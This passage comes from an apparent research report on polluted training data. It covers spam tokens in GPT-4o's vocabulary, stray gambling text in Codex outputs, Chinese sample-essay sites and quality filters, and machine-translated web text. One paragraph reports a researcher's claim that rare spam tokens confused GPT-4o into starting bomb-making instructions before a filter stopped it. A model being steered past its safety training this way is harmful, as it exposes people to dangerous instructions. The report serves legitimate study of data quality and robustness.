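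The group also tested whether lines fitted on one open corpus work for another. They mixed the same Chinese pages into four corpora and predicted the frequencies of polluted tokens in each from the others. For three of the corpora, at least 96% of the true frequencies fell within the predicted range, but for the fourth, Dolma, only 60–69% did. The range is wide by design, so this test does not require much precision. The mC4 estimate is a stricter test, and it was about 50% higher than the direct count. The 0.5% figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

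Zhang and colleagues add that the performer's name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". Nearly all of that difference comes from weighting by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two. The greeting is at position 188,633, so by this method the two phrases occur about equally often, which is still very odd for a sample of Chinese.

### GPT-4o's trouble with its own tokens

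A model receives each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the whole token, rather than as the characters inside it. These numbers start out random and become meaningful only if the token occurs in the training text. A phrase that has its own token but rarely occurs in training therefore has an embedding close to noise.

Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to explain and to repeat both normal and polluted tokens. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the explanations, and repetitions had to match exactly. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

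| Model | Explained, normal | Explained, polluted | Repeated, normal | Repeated, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo uses the older vocabulary, which splits the same phrases into shorter tokens, and it repeated every phrase. Its explanations were 13.9 points worse for spam phrases than for normal ones, presumably because spam phrases are obscure. GPT-4o's explanations were 44.3 points worse, so obscurity accounts for perhaps a third of that gap.

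To isolate the effect of the token within one model, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Tokenizer Bias*, asked GPT-4o to write a sentence with each of 166 Chinese tokens of two to eleven characters, then asked again with each phrase split into shorter words. Human raters, who did not know which version each sentence came from, gave the top mark to 41.6% of the sentences for whole tokens and 74.1% of those for split ones. About 35% of the sentences for whole tokens had nothing to do with the phrase, against 0.6% after splitting. GPT-4o could evidently interpret most of the phrases once they were split.

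### Whether OpenAI trained on the spam

Zhang and colleagues think that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4o on the spam but left it out of later training stages, and that this weakened the model's understanding of these tokens. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o tends to respond to one polluted token with another, as if they had appeared on the same pages in its training data.

Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere who has studied such tokens, described another possibility to MIT Technology Review. Companies usually build the vocabulary early and keep improving their filters during the months of training, so a phrase can be common in the text used to build the vocabulary but nearly absent from the text the model learns from.

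The repetition failures favour Land's account. If the model had trained on the same text that produced the vocabulary, the spam tokens would have appeared in its training data about as often as the normal tokens near them in the list. But it repeated 96% of the normal tokens and 54% of the spam tokens. Later training is unlikely to explain the gap, because it presumably leaves out many rare but normal words too. The model could also answer one spam token with another without having seen them together. Poorly trained embeddings may resemble each other, so that the model confuses them, and in gpt-oss the embeddings of such tokens are more alike than average.

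But gpt-oss also provides evidence that some spam got through. OpenAI published the model's weights in 2025, so anyone can inspect its embeddings and measure their lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. About 936 embeddings have a length near 2, and almost all of them belong to reserved tokens or to byte values that cannot occur in valid text. Training shrinks embeddings it never uses, which would explain this group. The spam tokens are not in this group, and many have lengths around 200, close to the longest for English words, so they probably appeared in the model's training data. The exact length is a poor guide to how often they appeared, because it also depends on the training method.

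GPT-5 had four attempts at translating each of 49 Chinese tokens, mostly spam, that have especially long embeddings in gpt-oss. It was right every time for 18 of them and wrong every time for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, was always right. GPT-5 could hardly translate a token that never appeared in its training text, so that text must have contained at least some of these phrases.

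The models may have learned these phrases from text outside porn and gambling sites. The code-sharing site GitHub hosts lists of phrases for moderators to block, as well as spam of its own, and GPT models did better on tokens with more search hits there (a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 would be a perfect match). This could mean that the models learned the phrases from GitHub, or only that phrases common on GitHub are common everywhere. Models trained after May 2024 could also have learned them from Cai's list of GPT-4o's longest tokens, which he had posted on GitHub.

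Block lists could therefore explain why GPT-5 knows some of the phrases, but they don't explain well why the phrases are in the vocabulary. A list contains each phrase once, and byte-pair encoding adds a phrase only if it is repeated many times. The vocabulary also contains fragments such as 天天中彩票能 ("win the lottery every day can"), which no moderator would think to block but which would come from sentences in spam text.

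OpenAI most likely built the vocabulary from badly filtered text, then removed most of the spam before training but left enough for its models to learn some of the phrases. If so, the 0.5% estimate describes the text used to build the vocabulary and greatly overstates how much spam GPT-4o was trained on. Any spam that remained also had less influence than its length suggests because, as KWillets pointed out on Language Log, turning a long spam phrase into a single token reduces its impact. The training formula counts that token as only one prediction.

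### Gambling phrases in 2026 outputs

In 2026, users of OpenAI's products began to report phrases of this kind in answers unrelated to gambling. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported finding them in messages and code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, around the times when it tried to edit a file.

Another user in the thread posted logs from 20 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex had finished a message in Japanese about a test plan and should then have called a tool to look up the date. Instead, it wrote the call as ordinary text, with a lottery phrase in the middle. The user saw this only in long sessions, and did not see it when repeating the task with the previous version.

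Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API had similar trouble. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 wrote a tool's name and a series of gambling brands, then repeated the tool's name until somebody restarted the server. The developer could not reproduce the fault after removing two settings, one of which had limited the model to zero tool calls. A company whose live service updates insurance details complained in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, the stray words came after a normal progress report. These individual complaints do not show how common the fault is.

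In these logs, the model seems to have gone wrong by producing near misses for "commentary", a word that belongs to the format of a tool call. In the first user's log, the English word appears next to the tool's name at the start of a call. In the February log, the Armenian word for "commentary" appears there instead, followed by the lottery phrase. Elsewhere in the first log, the Telugu word for "comment" is joined to the English letters "ary".

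The stray text consists of short, isolated phrases between pieces of tool-call formatting, so it does not look like a memory of spam pages either. Several of the phrases, including a Thai phrase about swearing an oath and the Chinese name 东臣, are among the tokens with especially long embeddings in gpt-oss. This suggests that the model sometimes outputs badly trained tokens when the format breaks down. Such tokens probably occurred at least occasionally in training, since training makes the model very unlikely to output a token that never appears in the training text.

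One user in the thread suspected that OpenAI had fine-tuned a model on polluted data, and the logs do not rule this out. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could see the Chinese characters and asked whether other models also produced them. They later asked for the IDs of the affected requests, but did not offer a cause.

### Stray text and the model's preferences

Another user in that thread worried that ChatGPT might be steering people towards something through covert advertising. The reported outputs name gambling sites but do not recommend them, and they appear in software tasks where nobody had asked about gambling. These faults do not show that the model has come to favour gambling. None of the studies of these tokens tested for such a preference, for example by asking the models for advice about betting or debt.

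The same tokens can also make a model look safer. For each phrase, Yang and colleagues collected four sentences, with each of the two models writing one for the whole token and one for the split version. They then had GPT-4 rank the four by privacy and security. GPT-4o's sentence for the whole token ranked first 60% of the time, and its sentence for the split version ranked first 12% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that GPT-4o had missed the sexual or gaming-related meaning of the whole tokens and had written about something else.

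These tokens can also make a model less safe. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4o would start giving bomb-making instructions if he first confused it with these tokens, although a separate filter blocked the answer before it was complete. He did not publish his tests. If his results are correct, it is probably because post-training had taught GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests in ordinary language, but this did not carry over to prompts full of tokens that were rare in its training data.

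## Chinese sample-essay sites and the classifiers that grade them

Sample-essay sites (范文网) publish free model texts that users can hand in after changing the names. Examples include year-end work reports for office workers, reflections on study sessions for Party members, and compositions on perseverance for pupils. An audit for spam phrases would classify all of these texts as normal.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected texts from several such sites for *HoWToBench*, a test of how well models write Chinese. They describe one, 第一范文网 (roughly "Number One Sample Essays"), as a source of contracts, plans, speeches, "conclusions" and "thoughts". The last two are probably translations of 总结, a summary of one's own work over a period, and 心得体会, the reflections people write after a course or a political meeting. School compositions are also easy to collect. Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026)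 scraped 1,081 sample essays for the gaokao, China's university entrance examination, when building *C-ReD*, a dataset for detecting machine-written Chinese.

It is hard to tell how much of the open Chinese corpora comes from these sites, because corpus builders usually describe their sources by corpus or by broad type, such as news and blogs, rather than by website. A rough calculation suggests that a single site adds little text. The 87,461 texts that Feng and colleagues scored from 第一范文网 come to about 0.35 gigabytes if they average 1,350 characters, like the practical texts in the finished benchmark. One monthly crawl by Common Crawl has about 1,000 gigabytes of Chinese, so 28 sites of that size would make up 1% of it. The site may hold far more than Feng and colleagues collected, and other sites may hold many copies of the same essays. Still, the claim that sample essays dominate Chinese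 training text would need a count to support it.

### Copying, splicing and rewording

A site owner without writers can fill a sample-essay site by scraping, which means running a program that copies pages from other sites. Search engines have little reason to show the same essay twice, so the owner gains by making the copy look new. The Chinese name for the result is 伪原创, "pseudo-original" text. The simplest method is to swap words for near-synonyms, as in this invented sentence from a work report:

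| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | 在领导的关心和同事的帮助下，我顺利完成了各项工作 |
| Reworded | 在上级的关怀和同仁的支持下，本人圆满完成了各项任务 |

Both versions mean that the writer completed all tasks successfully thanks to caring superiors and helpful colleagues. Their longest shared run is five characters. Official Chinese has many such pairs of interchangeable words, so a rewording program can change a work report heavily without making it sound odd, though it would do more damage to a recipe or a joke.

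Deduplication filters catch some of this. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a 3.8-terabyte corpus assembled from other open corpora, with a filter that removes a text if more than half of its characters are in repeated runs of 13. If the runs are 13 characters long and the filter checks them against the whole corpus, it works well against plain splicing, because an article pasted together from five others would consist almost entirely of repeated runs.

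Rewording easily defeats the same filter. If a program replaces one two-character word in every 14 characters, the stretches between replacements are 12 characters long. No run of 13 survives, so the measured repetition is zero although 86% of the text is unchanged.

Yu and colleagues instead compare whole pages and remove one of any pair whose overlap exceeds 0.7. If overlap is measured in runs of five words, changing one word in every 25 on a copied page lowers its overlap with the original to 0.67, so both pages stay.

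In *CCI4.0*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in a corpus with 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web text. They compare whole pages, then delete passages that match exactly, but only above a length setting of 800. If the program counts bytes, as such tools usually do, that is about 270 Chinese characters. An article spliced from shorter paragraphs would get through, as would a reworded article of any length.

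### From rules to language-model judges

Like the Luoyang repair page, a sample essay easily passes rules about the form of a page. *ChineseWebText 2.0* drops texts that have fewer than 200 characters, average under ten characters per line, or are less than 30% Chinese. These rules remove menus and lists of links but keep work reports.

A classifier then scores the remaining texts. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained theirs to tell good examples (Wikipedia entries, e-books, poetry, news, and questions with answers) from random pages of Common Crawl. Many of the random pages are also good, so the group had the classifier relabel a sample of them and retrained it on the new labels. Its architecture comes from automated essay scoring, the software that marks school compositions. It was not trained on those marks, so the shared architecture does not make it prefer school compositions. But the good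 examples are mostly edited prose on a definite subject, and a sample essay resembles them more than it resembles a typical web page.

More recent filters use a large language model to rate pages. The method comes from FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus built by having a model rate pages for educational value and training a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, applied it to Chinese in *CCI3.0-HQ*. They had Alibaba's Qwen2-72B rate about 145,000 web pages from 0 to 5. People and GPT-4 checked a subset and agreed with the ratings more than 80% of the time. The group then trained a classifier with about 0.5 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on the ratings, because running the 72-billion-parameter model on every page would have taken too much computation. Even the small classifier needed 9,700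 hours of graphics-processor time to score 1.5 billion pages. Pages that scored at least 3 went into the final 500-gigabyte corpus.

Wang and colleagues tested the classifier against three others on about 14,000 rated pages. Precision (P) is the share of accepted pages that are good, and recall (R) is the share of good pages that the classifier accepts. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for good and bad pages.

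| Classifier | Precision, good pages | Recall, good pages | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCI3.0-HQ | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| IndustryCorpus2 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| FineWeb-Edu (trained mainly on English) | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| ChineseWebText, first version | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

"Good" here means rated good by Qwen2-72B, which scored both the training pages and the test pages. The CCI3.0-HQ classifier was trained on Qwen2-72B's ratings, so it had an advantage over the other classifiers.

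The results also show that the different standards have little in common. The FineWeb-Edu classifier rejected almost every test page, and about 82% of its rejections were correct, so about 18% of the pages must be good. Accepting pages at random would therefore give a precision of about 0.18, the same as the ChineseWebText classifier's. Whether a page resembles an encyclopedia or news article evidently has little to do with whether Qwen2-72B rates it as educational.

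The recall of 0.38 also means that the winning classifier rejects most of the pages its teacher would have kept. If 180 of 1,000 pages were good, it would accept about 80 pages, about 68 of them good, and reject the other 112 good ones.

The choice of grading model can matter as much as the standard it applies. For *CC-zh*, a cleaned Chinese corpus on Hugging Face, Geralt-Targaryen had two sizes of Qwen2.5 rate the language quality of 2,000 texts. The larger model gave 72% of them a 4 or 5, and the smaller one 37%. Geralt-Targaryen chose the smaller model, partly because its ratings were more balanced, and removed every page that scored under 4. With the larger model, the same cut-off might have kept about twice as many pages.

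### Gains on exam questions

Wang and colleagues then trained small models, also with 0.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens from each of four Chinese corpora. They tested them on two Chinese exams and eight English tests. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Training text | Two Chinese exams | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| WanJuan | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| CCI3.0, before the educational filter | 29.5 | 32.6 |
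| SkyPile | 30.4 | 33.0 |
| CCI3.0-HQ | 32.9 | 35.0 |

The Chinese exams offer four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. Filtering raised the model's lead over guessing from 4.5 points to 7.9, a sizeable gain, though the model still gets about two-thirds of the questions wrong. When Chinese made up only 30% of the training text, filtering raised the score from 28.5% to 30.3%.

Yu and colleagues report a similar result for Fineweb-Edu-Chinese, which they built by filtering existing Chinese corpora using ratings from a smaller Qwen2 model. They trained one model with about 2 billion parameters on the filtered text and another on a random sample of the unfiltered text. The first scored clearly higher on the same two exams, but only after about 45,000 training steps. They also built a larger second version, with 420 billion tokens, which they expected to do better still but lacked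 the resources to test.

CCI4.0 is harder to assess. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on it scored 28.3% on the Chinese exams, compared with 32.4% for the model trained on CCI3.0-HQ and 27.3% for one trained on an English corpus. But only about a fifth of CCI4.0 is Chinese, so its lower score than CCI3.0-HQ could reflect the filter, the much smaller amount of Chinese text, or both.

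These experiments support the claim that the filters select text that helps with exams. They don't show whether that text also improves a model's judgement, or even its prose, because every question has a fixed right answer and the model only has to pick it. A filter could raise exam scores while letting in a lot of stock moralising.

### Why an orderly essay passes

A hypothetical school composition on perseverance appears on forty sites, with different synonyms in each version. It opens with a proverb about water wearing through stone. The next three paragraphs describe a historian who finished his book in disgrace, an inventor with a thousand failed light bulbs, and the writer's own struggle to learn to swim. The last paragraph calls on young people to set sail for their dreams.

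Yu and colleagues instructed their judge to rate pages on writing, educational value and usefulness. A page consisting only of advertisements or other irrelevant material gets a 0. A page gets a 2 if it treats a useful subject superficially or incoherently, and a 3 if it is coherent and suitable for teaching, even if it is incomplete. A 4 requires a clear and consistent style, a definite focus and very little irrelevant material. The composition would probably get a 3 or a 4. The instructions do not cover whether the text is original, whether its stories are true, or whether forty other pages make the same argument. The judge could not check for the repeated argument anyway, because it sees one page at a time.

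A work report would probably score lower on this scale. An account of a county office's year teaches a pupil nothing, so an educational filter may well reject it, while a page of advice on writing work reports, with three samples, might pass. Filters for language quality, such as the one behind CC-zh, don't mark the report down for this. How these filters affect sample essays therefore depends on the genre, and a filter's good exam results don't show which genres it let through.

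Filters based on predictability favour formulaic text more directly. Liu and colleagues sorted their texts by subject, measured how badly a language model predicted each one, and removed the worst 0.5% in each subject. This catches garbled pages but tends to keep formulaic text, because stock phrases are easy to predict and the filter doesn't remove text for being too predictable. Law and government had some of the lowest prediction errors, and games had the highest. Because the cut applies within each subject, the filter may still remove an unusual piece of official writing, but it is very unlikely to remove an ordinary one.

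Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier that may favour a particular kind of orderly prose. Its 220,000 good examples come from Chinese instruction datasets, which are collections of requests and answers for post-training, and its bad examples are random pages. Such a classifier presumably gives high scores to web pages that read like an assistant's answers. Sample-essay pages fit that description rather well, because they answer a request for a speech with a tidy speech.

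### Sample essays as a standard of good writing

Some people who work on Chinese writing value sample essays rather than treating them as junk. Feng and colleagues describe 第一范文网 and 九月范文网 ("September Sample Essays") as high-quality sources whose texts serve as examples for learners. They took reference texts from these two sites and three others and wrote matching tasks, so that they could compare a model's answer with a human one.

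Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the collected texts from 1 to 5, with instructions for each genre, and only those rated 4 or higher were considered as references. The percentages here are calculated from the study's counts.

| Site | Kind of text | Texts rated | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 第一范文网 | Sample essays | 87,461 | 84% |
| 中国作家网 | Literature by professional writers | 5,636 | 80% |
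| 浙江宣传 | Commentary by newspaper writers | 1,083 | 75% |
| 公文网 | Official documents, which the group bought | 15,883 | 45% |
| 九月范文网 | Sample essays | 13,704 | 24% |

The judge passed a slightly larger share of the free sample essays than of the work of professional authors. This doesn't show that the essays are better written, because the judge had different instructions for contracts and short stories. A pass is also weaker evidence of quality than it sounds. The instructions for fiction define a 3 or 4 on any criterion as average and reserve 5 for excellence, and only 1% of the texts from 第一范文网 got a 5. The gap between the two sample-essay sites is more informative, since they publish similar genres. It suggests that sample-essay sites differ too much for a filter to accept or reject them as a group. The counts need some caution, because the paper gives the size of each site's collection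 as about 30,000 texts, which matches neither number in the table.

There is better evidence for the references that survived. Human experts compared each one with answers from three language models, without relying on the judge's rating, and preferred the human text in 1,165 of 1,302 cases. The result pools all five sites, so the sample essays may have done better or worse than the rest, but it is a reason not to dismiss them. A competent sample speech is useful to someone who has to give a speech, and a language model trained without any would be a worse assistant.

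*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a second benchmark, from many of the same people, that uses the same five Chinese sites. It should not count as an independent assessment of them, because its table of ratings matches the first benchmark's to the last digit, even though the paper credits the ratings to a later Claude model.

The criteria in *HoWToBench* also discourage some features of this style. Endings should avoid "forced elevation" of tone or conclusion, and the call to set sail for one's dreams is a fair example of that. Ceremonial speeches should have a personal perspective instead of relying completely on conventional templates. Yet under their guidelines, the human experts also consider whether a text has a profound ending that leaves a lasting impression. Presumably the writer should end on a moral without seeming to strain for it, and a sample essay that does this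 would count as good writing under both documents.

Qing and colleagues use gaokao model essays to represent human writing in their dataset, and compare them with compositions that nine language models wrote for the same kind of exam task. A detector trained on this material learns that human compositions look like polished exam essays.

### What a model might pick up

The idea that sample essays change a model's values is a conjecture based on the genre's conventions, three of which seem most likely to matter.

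Official register is the most visible effect. A model that has read many work reports might answer a plain question about late buses with promises to "further strengthen coordination" and "earnestly implement" improvements. This would mainly be a fault of style, but it could also affect the content, because such phrases let an answer sound responsible without naming who is responsible.

The set moral ending could have a deeper effect on a model. *RAVEL* includes an example in which the model has to supply a missing passage from an opinion article on innovation. The human reference describes how foreign sellers priced a three-kilogram set of machine bearings at its weight in gold until China learned to make its own, then says the story teaches at least two lessons and gives them. The article appears to come from the commentary site rather than a sample-essay site, but it follows an anecdote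 with a lesson, just as the composition on perseverance does. A model with a strong habit of this kind might respond to a user's account of a divorce or a failed business with encouragement when the user wanted to know what went wrong.

Praise without judgement would be the most serious of the three. A typical sample work report contains pages on achievements, a sentence on unspecified shortcomings and a paragraph on resolve for the coming year. If a language model carried this pattern over to its own assessments, it would praise a bad business plan nearly as warmly as a good one. Researchers could measure this quite easily by giving the model pairs of plans, one with known flaws, and checking whether its verdicts differ.

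One objection is that a good text predictor learns which conventions belong in which genre. Training on work reports makes a closing pledge more likely in other work reports, but not necessarily in a conversation about buses, just as training on contracts does not make a model answer greetings with numbered clauses. On this view, the model has learned a genre, which is a skill and not a value in the sense this report uses. The conjecture holds only if the habit spreads to requests that don't call for the genre.

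A result from Yu and colleagues suggests that a model partly picks up the style of its pretraining text. They trained a model only on Cosmopedia-Chinese, 15 million texts that another language model had written in the style of textbooks, stories and how-to guides. Its exam scores improved little, which they attribute partly to repetitive rhetorical structures in the texts. But human evaluators found its answers consistently well structured and full of information, like the training texts. They give no figures for this finding. The case is also extreme, because sample essays would be mixed with many other kinds of text in pretraining data.

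### Other sources of the same style

Even if Chinese models moralise, sample essays may not be the reason. If the people who rank a model's replies in post-training prefer a neat structure and an encouraging last paragraph, the model will produce more of both, whatever its pretraining data contained. Work on detection offers some indirect support for this. LAPD, one of the detectors that Qing and colleagues test, relies on the statistical traces left in a model's text by alignment, a part of post-training. Those traces could include a formulaic style, but the detector would work just as well on traces that readers never notice.

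Synthetic text is another possible explanation for edifying endings. To produce the stories in Cosmopedia-Chinese, Yu and colleagues told the model to write in the first person, like someone sharing an experience on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and to end each story with an instructive new insight. The prompt is public, so the source of these morals is known. The stories make up 21.5% of the collection, about 3 million texts. For a model trained on this collection, they would be a more direct cause of such endings than school compositions, whose number is unknown.

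Models can also acquire mannerisms from one another through training data. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B to generate Smoltalk-Chinese, a set of about 70,000 Chinese conversations for post-training, so a model trained on it learns to answer as those two do. Liu and colleagues then included the set among the good examples for their web classifier. A mannerism from one company's post-training could therefore influence which web pages are used to pretrain a later model. Language models used as judges may also share preferences. In *HoWToBench*, the ratings that different models gave to the same answers correlated with each other above 0.5, while those from GLM and GPT-4o correlated very poorly with the ratings of human experts.

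Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. If the stock endings are already common in a model before post-training, even in reply to prompts that don't resemble school compositions, post-training cannot be the whole cause. If they appear only after post-training, sample essays are at most a minor cause. To isolate the effect of the essays, researchers would need to train a second model with the essays replaced by other fluent Chinese text. The replacement should include essays and speeches by people who had something particular to say. Otherwise the second model might moralise less only because it had never learned to write a speech.

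## Machine-translated pages in smaller languages

A content farm that publishes in Chinese can copy from millions of Chinese pages, but for one that publishes in Swahili or Amharic, the cheapest source is usually machine-translated English text. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) concludes from Common Crawl data that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in smaller languages. It also finds that publishers do not pick English text at random for mass translation. This selection probably matters more for model values than the translation errors do.

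### Sentences that exist in many languages

It is hard to tell from one sentence whether a machine translated it, so Thompson's group, most of them at Amazon, counted how many languages each sentence exists in. They started from ccMatrix, a public collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from Common Crawl. Its makers had used a program called LASER, which gives sentences with the same meaning similar lists of numbers, whatever their language, and had paired sentences whose numbers were unusually close.

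Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into sets, working from the best match to the worst. Suppose an early pair links "Choose your friends carefully" to a Spanish sentence, and neither is in a set yet. The two then form a new set. If a later pair links the same English sentence to a Swahili one, the Swahili sentence joins the set, which now covers three languages. The program skips any pair whose sentences are both already in sets. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, such as two Spanish versions that differ only in a comma. This left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, grouped into 2.2 billion sets.

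| Languages in the set | Share of sets | Share of sentences | Length of English sentences (characters) | Translation quality | "Conversation and opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 103.7 | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 86.0 | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 71.2 | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 59.9 | 68.3 | 40.1% |

The last three rows together contain 57.1% of the translated sentences, not of all sentences on the web. In the underlying crawls, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences had a translation. The translated share was much larger in some smaller languages, but the group could calculate it only for the 54 largest of the 90, so their claim about the very smallest is an extrapolation.

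Sentences in small languages also tend to belong to larger sets of translations. The average set size, which Thompson and colleagues call parallelism, was 8.6 for the ten smallest languages and 4.0 for the ten largest. A likely reason is cost. A maker of hiking boots that pays its translators might choose only French, German and Japanese, while a publisher with a free translation program can add Swahili at no extra cost. Translated text in Swahili therefore comes disproportionately from publishers who translated into every language they could.

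The main evidence that machines did this work is the quality scores. CometQE, a program trained on human ratings of translations, scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight directions, such as English to Chinese. Translations from sets of eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower than those from sets of two, and sentence length did not explain the difference. Careful human translators have no obvious reason to do worse on texts that exist in many languages. The ParaCrawl team, which built another collection of translated sentences, also told Thompson's group that removing pages with traces of common translation plug-ins had eliminated most of ParaCrawl's material in small languages that popular translation programs support.

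### Advice articles for every language

Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences into 20 topics. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of sentences in sets of two and 40.1% in sets of eight or more. Between the same groups, the share of business and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, law and government from 7.2% to 4.8%, and news from 12.2% to 9.5%.

Thompson and colleagues then read 100 of the conversation and opinion sentences from the large sets. Most were only five to ten words long and meant little alone, so the group searched the web for them. The vast majority came from articles that took little expertise or effort to write, on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, deciding to be happy, and six tips for new boat owners. The English did not read like a translation. The group concluded that somebody had produced the articles in English, probably to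 earn advertising money, and then machine-translated them into many languages for the same reason.

An article on being taken seriously at work probably assumes that the reader works in an office, has a boss who rewards confidence, and sees their career as their own project. Such articles are a small part of the English web, but they may be a substantial part of what a crawler can find in a smaller language. A model that learns the language from that crawl would be exposed to this outlook far more often than speakers of the language express it.

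The topic figures may exaggerate the shift. People in eight countries could each write "You never know what will happen" independently, and LASER would still match the sentences. Such short remarks would end up in large sets, and the linguists would classify them as conversation. The web search makes this less likely as the main explanation, but it covered only 100 sentences. The share of religious content also grew, from 3.4% to 5.4%, and some of that growth may be scripture, which people have long translated by hand into hundreds of languages.

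Two features of the data probably inflate the estimate of how much text is machine-translated. LASER rates machine translations as slightly closer to the original than human ones, so ccMatrix is more likely to have missed the human ones. Common Crawl follows links, and multilingual sites link their language versions to one another, so it may collect more translated pages than an even sample of the web would. The quality scores cover only eight translation directions, all between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and none into a small language. Machine translation into small languages is usually worse, so this gap hardly undermines the conclusion. The share of machine-translated text in any particular small language is still unknown.

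### Crawls after 2020

The crawls behind ccMatrix ran from December 2017 to February 2020, and Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public collection that would support the same analysis. Language models have since made it cheap to translate pages and to write new ones.

The same test on a current crawl could easily find less machine text even if there were more of it. Better translation programs would narrow the gap in quality scores. A farm could also ask a language model for a separate article on happiness in each of forty languages. The articles would share a subject and an outlook but no sentences, so they would form no sets. Counting such pages requires a detector that works within each language, but in small languages its makers would struggle to find text they knew a person had written.

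### A human audit of 205 corpora

In an earlier audit, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked about 100 lines from each of 205 corpora, each being one language's part of a larger collection. Those who did not know a language used dictionaries and web searches. The volunteers found no correct sentences in 15 corpora, and fewer than half the sentences were correct in 87, including those 15.

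Of the 87 bad corpora, 67 came from three collections of sentence pairs, which are meant for training translation programs rather than chatbots. The other 20 were among the 99 corpora that the volunteers checked in OSCAR and mC4, two multilingual collections of ordinary web text. The audit also concentrated on the smallest corpora, so its counts do not represent a typical language.

A builder who checks only a random sample of a whole collection would miss these problems. In mC4, 72% of lines were correct when every language counted equally, but 93% were correct when languages were weighted by size, because English and a few other large languages dominate. Many of the errors were basic. For example, much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 was actually Twi, a language of Ghana.

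Machine-translated filler would mostly have passed the audit. The volunteers had no label for unnatural-sounding sentences in the right language, and they were instructed to be forgiving about translation mistakes. Kreutzer and colleagues name the share of machine-made text as an important gap in their analysis. Their counts therefore don't measure machine translation, and a small-language corpus could score well while consisting largely of translated advice articles.

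The bad sentence pairs may still have contributed to bad web pages. One pair matches an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A program that learns from such pairs may produce fluent translations with the wrong facts. Across 21 languages, the quality of a translation model trained on similar data correlated with the share of correct pairs (0.44) and more strongly with the amount of data (0.66). Pages translated by a poor program then enter the next crawl, where a corpus builder may collect them as examples of the language.

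### Wikipedias without writers

Corpus builders usually treat Wikipedia as good text. They include it in training data and use it to train language detectors and quality filters, so a poor-quality Wikipedia edition can also affect which web pages they keep.

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues applied filters designed for messy web text to every Wikipedia edition except English. The filters removed 29% of all articles and 12% of the text. Nearly all the removed articles were close copies of others in the same edition. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "Reference".

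Most of this is template text rather than translation. Tatariya and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that bots wrote 99% of the Cebuano Wikipedia. The filters can catch a failed translation if the two languages use different scripts. For example, they removed most of the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming because it was a copy of the English one. But fluent machine translations pass the filters, and Tatariya and colleagues consider them hard to detect without human readers.

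The Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. About 60,000 people speak the language, but only one or two of them contributed over two decades, according to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a reposted statement in which a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation programs had often filled them with nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, citing a 2025 MIT report, adds that people who did not speak Greenlandic used these programs to produce much of the text.

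Tatariya and colleagues also tested whether the removed text had been useful. They trained small models, with about 10 million parameters, on the raw and the filtered Wikipedia in 50 languages and had them sort texts by topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, most scores changed by less than 0.05. The Cebuano model improved by 12% after filtering. The Acehnese model scored 0.12 lower, probably because filtering had removed more than half of an edition that had only 13,000 articles. When the group instead adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, it scored 0.08 higher with the filtered text. Even repetitive text may therefore help a model trained from scratch in a very small language, while a model already trained on other languages does better without it. However, sorting texts by topic does not measure a model's attitudes.

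### Corpora translated on purpose

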